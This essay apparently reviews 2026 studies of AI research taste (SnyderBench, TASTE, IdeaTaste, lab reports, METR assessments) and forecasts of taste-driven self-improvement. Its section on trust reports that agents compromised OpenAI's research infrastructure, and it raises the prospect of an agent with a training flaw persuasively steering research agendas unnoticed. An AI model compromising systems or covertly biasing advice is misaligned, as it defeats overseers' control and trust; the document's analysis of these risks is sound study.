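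Someone who still holds the strict form of the claim can say that it applies to laboratory work, where sensory detail matters more, and none of these tests is evidence against that.

These results don't count against the loose form of the claim, because the models still drew on human experience indirectly. GPT-4.1 needed thousands of results from human research before it could forecast well. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' literature review in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each version was run only once. The results also don't affect the constitution reading.

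The agents hardly needed the weighting part of taste. People had already decided that deception and sycophancy were worth reducing, which benchmarks should represent them, and how much loss of general ability was too much. The agents only had to find a method that scored well by those standards.

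## How well machines choose the problem itself

Testers can automatically score a machine's experiments on a problem people have chosen, but not the machine's own choice of problem, because no program can calculate how much a question matters. Five studies from 2026 used stand-ins for good taste: a leading scholar's published papers, researchers' preferences between proposals, the work a field published next, the verdicts of AI auditors, and the next steps that authors recommended for their own projects. None found that machines clearly chose problems better than experts did, but some of the stand-ins are so weak that a low score is hard to interpret.

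### Proposing a question

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research proposals with the work of Jim Snyder, an eminent political economist and one of Hall's former advisors. The test, called SnyderBench, gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics, producing more than 260 usable proposals in total.

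AI graders and PhD candidates in American politics saw each proposal next to a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. They also judged which proposal would teach people more about an important question, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

Early models tended to suggest comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effects from those of whatever led states to adopt it. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have produced designs that graders preferred to his. The newer models look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who receives a treatment. For example, towns where a certain kind of candidate barely won are similar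 to towns where that kind of candidate barely lost, so researchers can attribute later differences to the election result.

The same models mostly failed to come up with better questions. Graders often found their questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's, although the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet have learned what makes political research important, or that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in such a field, which would leave models nothing to learn. They also wonder whether good questions are among Imas's relational goods, which people value because a person made them. But the graders didn't know who had written each proposal, so authorship can't explain their preferences unless they guessed it from the style.

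The main weakness of SnyderBench is that it compared highly cited papers from Snyder's long career with every usable proposal the models wrote. This makes the models' questions look worse than they would next to Snyder's ordinary ideas, including those he abandoned. For research design, the comparison may favor the models, since many of his papers are decades old and methods have improved. Nobody carried out the AI proposals, either, and Si and colleagues found that AI ideas can seem less promising once someone tries them.

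Kanke did have the models' proposals carried out. Six models, each working alone and as a team of copies, proposed five experiments for each of seven papers, and other agents then attempted all 415 resulting experiments. AI reviewers judged that 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and only about 5% opened a new direction. Many were predictable, since 44% matched a follow-up that the six models had listed after reading only the paper. For one paper on faster text generation, the four larger models all wrote down the same check first, alone and in teams.

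AI judges still rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way that the reviewers didn't consider obvious. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed two-thirds of all the experiments that went beyond a paper in a non-obvious way. Each experiment had to run within 45 minutes on a single GPU, which discouraged ambitious proposals.

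The agents were less impressive at choosing among their own ideas. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment the agent had written down first by only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), so the ranking may have added nothing. The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. Agents also tended to rank experiments higher when they were likely to pass their thresholds. First choices passed 47% of the time and last choices 29%. The agents may therefore have used the forecasting part of taste in place of the weighting part.

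The main weakness is the standard of comparison, since no person judged any of the experiments. Two of the three auditors were among the models under test, and all three saw the results before rating an experiment's value. The auditors also tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, as the agents did. The 38% therefore measures how closely AI systems agree. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully.

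### Choosing between two proposals

A machine might recognise a good research question even if it can't invent one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well in tests keep failing against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

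Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, the overall figure was 49%, but it was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, required the two scores to differ by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. They had to combine scores from different people to make this estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

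The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. If a model guessed on 92 independent pairs, the standard deviation of its score would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 5 percentage points

so Fable 5 was only about two standard deviations above chance. No other model was clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. Models seem to have favored proposals that answered the question closely, although Baig and colleagues had advised them against this. When the researchers hid the question, models' accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This preference probably comes from training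 models to follow instructions, and it looks much easier to correct than a general inability to judge research.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One of the researchers behind the test replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. The test is also too small to rank the models reliably, since it had only ten researchers and 92 overlapping pairs.

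Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models more context. Each of their 80 pairs described a machine learning project's goal and results, followed by two possible next steps, one from the project's own authors and one from a similar paper. In one example, a team had trained an agent to search biomedical papers. The team's next step was to give the agent tools scientists use, such as citation tracking. The alternative was to let experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions.

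The models saw each pair in both orders. A model was counted as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their suggestion both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The eight models scored from 45.0% to 67.5%. They chose the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and in the rest their answer changed with the order. Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, but they saw each in only one order, so guessing would score 50%. The last column of the table averages each model's choices over the two orders to make them roughly comparable with the people's.

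| Who chose | Authors' step both times | Alternative both times | Answer changed with order | Authors' step, average over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |
| Ten people (23 pairs) | – | – | – | 61% |

By this measure, six of the eight models agreed with the authors slightly more often than the people did. Trehan and Chopra don't make this comparison, and it is weak evidence. The people judged fewer pairs than the models did, and different ones, and six of the ten people had at most three years' experience in machine learning. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that people have an advantage.

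The study's main weakness is that nobody knows whether the authors' suggestion was better than the alternative. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge this, so they don't describe agreement with the authors as accuracy. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both to extract the suggestions and to screen the alternatives, so its biases may have affected which pairs they kept.

### Anticipating what a field will do

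*IdeaTaste* compares AI agents' research proposals with the work a whole research community went on to publish. The agents could search the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, and the comparison used papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026. Six models produced more than 90,000 proposals across the full set of experiments.

The first comparison is between the sources that a proposal and a paper cite:

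similarity = number of sources both cite ÷ number of sources either cites

If two documents each cite 20 sources and share 5, they cite 35 different sources in total, so their similarity is 5 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.14. The test pairs each document with its closest counterpart in the other set and combines the results. For the ideas, an AI judge compares five features of each document: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction *p* of human papers share a feature with a closely related human paper, its weight is −log₂ *p*, so a feature with *p* = 1/2 has a weight of 1 and a feature with *p* = 1/16 has a weight of 4.

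By the weighted measure, human papers shared only 10.5% to 13.9% of their features with other human papers, depending on the area. The agents reached about 26% of this "human level" on citations and 18% on ideas, so they anticipated only about 2% of the human features. Results were little better for agents that knew more about their field or for populations with up to 17 times as many proposals.

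*IdeaTaste* concludes that agents find a research community's directions more easily than they turn them into the approaches the community adopts. For example, models made of many specialised parts run slowly when the computer has to keep fetching parts from memory. One human paper retrained the model to reuse parts it had used recently, while an AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which parts it would need. In one area, agents that had topics and could read each other's proposals covered most of the tasks and methods that people used, but only about half of the combinations.

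But this conclusion overstates how well the models choose problems. Human papers also match each other much more often on problems than on approaches, because an approach is more specific. In machine learning systems, both models were well below the human level on problems too. There, 28.3% of human papers shared a problem with a closely related human paper, while proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problems of fewer than 2% of human papers and those by Llama 4 Scout matched between 7.1% and 12.1%.

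The main weakness of the comparison is that people had more recent information. Researchers publishing in August 2026 could all respond to a discovery made that February, but the agents' library stopped in December 2025. Researchers also hear about each other's work before publication, as Collins emphasises. Two human papers may match because both groups heard the same news, and a match of that kind is weak evidence about their taste. The study also left out leading models such as GPT-6 Astra.

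### Agreement with experts and being right

Agreement with experts is a good measure of taste only if the experts are usually right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability *p*, the 53% agreement that Baig and colleagues found before discussion and filtering gives *p* ≈ 0.62. A perfect judge would therefore match only 62% of those researchers' choices, 12 points above chance. On the final 92 pairs, 77% agreement gives *p* ≈ 0.87. If Fable 5 picks the better proposal with probability *q*, it matches a researcher's choice with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). Setting this to 0.60 gives *q* ≈ 0.64. Under these assumptions, the filtered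 test shows a real gap between Fable 5 and the researchers, which the unfiltered judgements could not have shown.

The same arithmetic shows that experts can disagree often even when there is a shared standard to aim at. If each researcher is right 62% of the time, a majority of eleven researchers would be right about 80% of the time, and two such panels would agree on about two-thirds of pairs. If the individual choices were random, the panels would agree on only half. Hall and Myers could therefore look for a hidden standard by recruiting more graders. Low agreement is also consistent with their graders' preference for Snyder's questions. If each grader independently chose his question 60% of the time, two graders would agree on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, but he would still win overall.

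All this assumes that the researchers' errors are independent. Researchers who attend the same conferences may share the same mistakes, and then a larger panel only makes everyone more confident. A panel of biologists in 1870 might well have agreed that Mendel's peas weren't worth following up. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave discusses a paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington, who claim that language models can outperform human peer reviewers. Critics fear that writing today's standards into a reviewer's prompt would "lock in the permanent victory" of whatever views now dominate a discipline. A model that scored perfectly on a test like TASTE could have the same effect.

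High agreement with authors' choices doesn't require good judgement. In 64 of the 80 pairs in Trehan and Chopra's study, the authors' next step was closer in meaning to the project's description than the alternative was. A simple rule that always picked the closer option would have no research taste, but it would agree with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models did.

In *IdeaTaste*, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers who didn't know the source gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few human ideas but scored 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers, and its proposals scored higher than the human papers for soundness and contribution. The review covered only about 16 proposals per model, so the exact scores are uncertain. But Llama 4 Scout was so far behind that matching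 human ideas is clearly a poor guide to a proposal's quality.

### Bad taste or different taste

A machine may disagree with experts because it forecasts badly or because it ranks the importance of results differently. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement, which gives some idea of how common each cause is among people.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
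|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Misreading the proposal | 17% |
| Not knowing about earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were mainly about what matters. About as many came from different forecasts, and many of the others came from mistakes that more time or better writing could have prevented. So not every disagreement about research is a clash of values that evidence can't settle. Some of the machines' disagreements with people may also come from different forecasts or preventable mistakes.

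Trehan and Chopra tested whether their models could predict the authors' choices but preferred the alternatives. In 157 cases where a model had chosen the alternative in both orders, they asked it to predict the authors' choice instead. The model still picked the alternative both times in 114 cases, and switched to the authors' suggestion in both orders in only 11. Most of the divergence therefore looks like a failure to predict the authors' choices, although a model may also have assumed that sensible authors would share its view.

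Some of the switches look like informed disagreement. One project had built a team of AI agents for scientific work, which sent a task to the right agent 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that errors would accumulate, so that a ten-step job would have every step sent to the right agent only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and recommended making long jobs more reliable. When it had to predict the authors' choice, it pointed out that one agent received the right tasks only 75% of the time, and chose their plan to improve the coordinating software. Both suggestions are reasonable, so it would be unfair to count the first as poor taste.

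The blinded reviews in *IdeaTaste* provide more direct evidence of bad taste. Reviewers rated the chance of success at 46.6 out of 100 for AI proposals that matched no human paper, and 72.4 for human papers that matched no AI proposal. When proposals and papers did match, the ratings were closer, at 54.2 and 69.0. However, reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers came from a machine, and this suspicion may have lowered their ratings.

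A machine can also have a good idea and then fail to recognise it. Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors were impressed by some of the directions that the agents proposed, but the agents soon rejected these directions after trying them on poor or artificial data. This fits Kanke's finding that agents propose many worthwhile experiments but don't reliably pick the best. It also suggests that the agents' main difficulty was in evaluating ideas. (The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves.)

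### How the rival views explain the results

Yang's account of the body and lived experience fits the SnyderBench results well. A model trained on text can learn good study design because textbooks describe the methods, but the value of a new question may depend on something that no established framework covers. However, political science and machine learning are poor fields for testing whether lacking a body matters, because researchers in both work mostly with data and text. The human graders also had bodies and years of experience, and they still couldn't agree on which questions were good. Yang could reply that people with different lives judge differently, which would explain the disagreement but make it harder to say what the machines got wrong. The account would have stronger support if machines fell further behind when choosing problems in laboratory biology, which none of these studies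 tested.

People who think that judgement requires a stake can also point to the contrast in SnyderBench. They can argue that whether a design answers its question convincingly doesn't depend on what the judge wants, but the importance of a question depends on somebody's interests. This view easily explains why the graders disagreed, since they may care about different parts of politics. It explains the models' overall disadvantage less easily. If importance varied freely with each grader's interests, some graders should have preferred the machines' questions about as often as others preferred Snyder's. Defenders would have to say that the graders shared enough interests for some questions to matter to nearly all of them, but a machine could learn about those shared interests from text.

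More reasoning also improved Fable 5's agreement with the safety researchers, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. Thinking for longer doesn't give a model anything to lose, so having nothing to lose can't explain all of its earlier deficit. But the other leading models didn't benefit consistently, and Fable 5's 12-point gain amounts to only about 11 of the 92 pairs. These results don't affect the constitution reading.

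On the prediction view, the models lack training on this task. Developers can reward a model thousands of times for writing code that runs, but they have few examples of good and bad research questions to train it on. Gong and colleagues' trained model sorted research pitches far more accurately than leading models without the training. Models also do better when they have more information. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) found that, on several criteria, GPT-5 Pro's ratings of economics and social science papers agreed with human experts' ratings nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the papers were complete, so the model could read the results, which nobody has when choosing a problem.

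The evidence that training would close the gap is still incomplete. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, some, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, improved, but others, such as Opus 5, did not. The models often derived crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. In the discussion of *TASTE*, the researcher who replied to readers also doubted that training on one such test would improve results on others, because if it did, models would probably be much stronger already.

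Defenders of the prediction view also have to say what a model should learn to predict. *TastyBench* and Tong and colleagues used citations, which partly reflect fame and fashion. Researchers' preferences are available sooner, but at 53% agreement a single opinion is very weak evidence, so developers would need many for each proposal. A model trained on those opinions would learn the researchers' shared mistakes along with their good judgement, and the results that could correct those mistakes might take ten years to arrive.

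## Who sets the direction where AI systems already do research

The companies that build AI systems now use them for research every day, but people there still choose the questions. This may be because the machines choose badly, which more training might change. It may instead be because the companies don't yet trust the machines with the decision, in which case better monitoring might be enough, even if the machines' taste doesn't improve. Or people may want to make the decision themselves, and they might keep it however good the machines become.

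Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which sell these systems and decide what to publish about them.

### What people still decide

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

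OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because tokens measure length. A recommendation to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Agents could therefore influence many decisions without noticeably raising planning's share of the tokens.

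OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that by October agents were completing 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines self-reported figures from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

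| Task | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose researchers delegated only the first and last tasks in the table, and monitoring made up 20% of the total. Overall success would be 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%. If monitoring grew to 60% of the total, overall success would rise to 57%, even though the agents hadn't improved at either task.

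Agents also succeeded more often at analytical assignments (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Analytical work is closer to interpreting results, so the success rates don't fit a simple division between routine work for machines and judgement for people, although somebody had already decided what the agents should analyse.

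OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, those who worked on pretraining (the first stage of training, on text) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These accounts rely on memory, and it is often hard to say afterwards who had an idea first in a long conversation.

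Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic applies the word to work that Claude does under human supervision, and its own models made the ratings. Claude can lead a project in this sense without having chosen it.

### What outside reviewers found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. METR has had more access to these companies than most outsiders. Kanke cites the report for the finding that there was no evidence that laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas. But METR was mainly investigating the risk of agents operating outside their developers' control, not the quality of the agents' research taste, and the companies have released several stronger models since March.

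METR then studied only Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages quoted in the newsletter thezvi, it interviewed about 15 key staff and saw internal documents on research that agents had contributed autonomously. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI use. But staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

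In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, people remain in charge at least partly because AI can't yet do this work alone.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it didn't want to give other developers information that could speed them up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public therefore can't tell how often agents at Anthropic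 tried to set a direction and failed, or how often nobody asked them to set one.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The same caution applies when researchers say that agents lack taste, as some at OpenAI do, because they can misjudge their advantage over agents as easily as their own speed. One of the OpenAI researchers thought he was better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

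### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic tried to measure this advantage directly in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The company looked at sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

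Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, the standard error of the second figure is about 4 percentage points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain a score that far above half.

But Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the person could have done better. Almost any adviser looks good next to someone's worst decisions. A footnote gives the results for another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that the best model also scored 20% on strong decisions, and that a fraction *s* of all decisions are strong. The share of decisions on which the model would do better is

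0.64 × (1 − *s*) + 0.20 × *s*

This falls below one half once *s* exceeds about 0.32. If researchers make a strong choice more than a third of the time, replacing all their choices with the model's would usually make things worse. A researcher who asked the model for advice only when stuck might still benefit, if she could tell when she was stuck.

The check on strong decisions also shows that the judge didn't simply rate whatever another Claude had written higher. However, the judge could see how things turned out, and a sensible step can still produce nothing useful. The test also mostly covered experimental taste, because the researcher had already decided what to investigate.

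In an Anthropic experiment on training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, two researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week, while AI agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage in research taste, by which it means deciding what to work on, whether to believe a result and when to give up on an approach.

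### Answering a question without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the last two of those judgements in an experiment run outside the companies. The experiment used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables have shifted. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for GPUs. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the results.

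The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

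Both agents had also dropped their more promising ideas after weak tests on hand-picked or artificial data. If, hypothetically, a quick test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, the agent will drop a true hypothesis 70% of the time. If it tests three true hypotheses this way, it will drop all of them with probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, and may then write a paper reporting that nothing works. An experienced researcher would consider how likely the test was to detect a real effect before trusting a negative result.

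The agents also misjudged when to stop. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent used less than half of its model-use budget and finished with hours to spare, although its paper didn't meet its own standard for success.

The agents also responded poorly to criticism. A separate copy of the model refereed their papers and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. It found many of the faults that the human authors later found, including the hand-picked examples. The agents needed to change the experiment, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also treated serious and minor objections as about equally important. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. But both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked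 just as perceptive.

In TasteVal, the same model came close to the best human experts, with a compute multiplier of 0.84. The most obvious difference is that TasteVal gave it a score after each experiment. Without a score, it had to choose its own criteria for what counted as an answer, and it chose poor ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions were also broader and the runs longer than in TasteVal. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the experiment on one of the papers with different software and made nearly all the same mistakes. Better models than these two now exist, and two papers are too few to show how often such failures occur.

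These results support the view that machines can't yet direct a whole project. They don't concern the choice of project, because the people who wrote the two questions had already decided that the answers were worth months of work.

### Questions that mathematicians had already asked

In mathematics it is especially easy to mistake solving problems for choosing them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, but that number doesn't show who chose the problems. One of the manuscripts claims to prove a case of the Hodge conjecture, which the British mathematician William Hodge proposed in 1950, so people had recognised the importance of the question long before the model existed. Even a model that picked this case from a list of open problems would mainly have had to predict which ones it could solve, because the people who compiled the list had already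 judged how much each problem mattered.

Machines can pose mathematical questions as well. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote Graffiti, a program that produced conjectures about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). Many were inequalities, such as a claim that one property of a graph is never larger than another. A later version kept a new inequality only if it gave a tighter limit than all the earlier ones for at least one stored graph. Mathematicians including Paul Erdős found some of Graffiti's conjectures interesting enough to work on.

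Graffiti, a program that generated mathematical conjectures, had no experience of mathematics beyond its stored examples, and nothing at stake. Its success is evidence against the idea that only someone who has lived as a mathematician can pose a question worth answering. But its rule measured whether a conjecture added information, not whether that information mattered, so people still did most of the selection by picking the interesting conjectures out of hundreds.

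### Trust and the wish to decide

Safety concerns restrict what agents may do. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter limits. It restricted Astra further in August, when early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. But people were already choosing the research agenda before July, so these incidents can't be the original reason they choose it.

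An agent also doesn't need dangerous access to recommend a research agenda. A laboratory could let it read past results and write a proposal, while people take every action. If safety were the only obstacle, we would expect companies to ask for many such proposals already, unless they also distrust the advice. They may have reason to distrust it, because an agent that favoured certain projects due to a flaw in its training could argue for them persuasively, and reviewers might not notice the pattern for months.

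Trust is also harder to earn for large decisions because there are fewer of them. Suppose an agent picks the better of two projects 60% of the time. To show that this is two standard errors better than guessing, a laboratory needs *n* decisions such that

2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*) = 0.1

which gives *n* = 100. An agent can complete a hundred small tasks in a day, but a laboratory that makes ten major decisions a year would need ten years, even if it could find out what the rejected projects would have produced. An agent could therefore become good at choosing projects well before anyone had enough evidence to rely on it. From outside, that would look much the same as an agent with poor taste.

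Researchers seem willing to hand over the work itself. In a poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. In a separate survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep its coding agents. These answers are about help with tasks people have chosen, and someone may gladly delegate the coding but still want to decide what it is for.

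OpenAI gives reasons for human control that don't depend on whether people or machines choose better. It says that whether to proceed towards AI systems that improve themselves must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI also plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and describes it as working under human supervision, so the company doesn't treat better research ability as a sufficient reason to give up control. Such a public commitment is easy to make while people still think they choose better than the machine, but it would be harder to keep if a laboratory believed that its agents chose better and a competitor had already put its own agents in charge.

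## Why forecasters disagree about how soon taste can be automated

Forecasters give very different answers about how soon AI agents could choose research better than people do, partly because they represent taste in different ways. Some treat it as a quantity that grows with computing power, and their dates depend heavily on how fast they think it grows. Others count it as part of engineering. Most are forecasting AI research on AI, where better taste could speed up the next improvement in taste, so a small change in assumptions about taste can move the date by years.

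### Taste as a quantity

Taste has its largest role in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and other forecasters. Their definition of research taste covers both problem selection and experimental taste. In their forecast, AI first takes over a company's coding, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, and then keeps improving without human researchers. They expect taste to drive the last stage, because extra coding ability helps less and less once a company has more experiments to run than its computers can handle.

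The forecasters measure taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment, and set the median researcher's taste at 1. In the original version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, had a taste of 3.7. They assume that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor:

3.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.53

A researcher one standard deviation above the median gets about 1.5 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher does, and a researcher two standard deviations above gets about 2.3 times as much.

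An AI system's position on this scale rises with the logarithm of its effective compute, which is the computing power developers would need to train an equally good system with today's methods. It grows when developers use more chips or better software. A company's overall taste is the average taste of its researchers, with AI replacing anyone it outperforms. AI raises this average only a little while it replaces only the weakest researchers, and much more once it outperforms them all.

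The forecasters had to guess how many standard deviations of research taste AI gains as effective compute grows, which they call the slope. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published new estimates, including Brendan Halstead's first. The last column of the table gives them in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

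| Forecaster | Slope | Taste of a top researcher | ECI points per doubling of AI taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 10 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The translation assumes that the slope is the number of standard deviations gained per year of progress at the current rate of 15 ECI points a year. For Kokotajlo, this gives about 8, the same figure Jaffe and Sherburn report.

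### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

Let *S* be the efficiency of a company's AI software, *T* its research taste and *X* the rate at which it can run experiments. In the AI Futures Model, software improves at the proportional rate

(d*S*/d*t*) ÷ *S* = *T* × *X* ÷ *S*^*β*

where *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each time *S* doubles, the company needs 2^*β* times as much research effort (*T* × *X*) to keep improving at the same rate.

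Better software also raises taste. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If the company buys no more chips and its coding gets no faster, doubling *S* doubles effective compute and multiplies taste by 2^*m*. When *m* is greater than *β*, taste grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling of *S* takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

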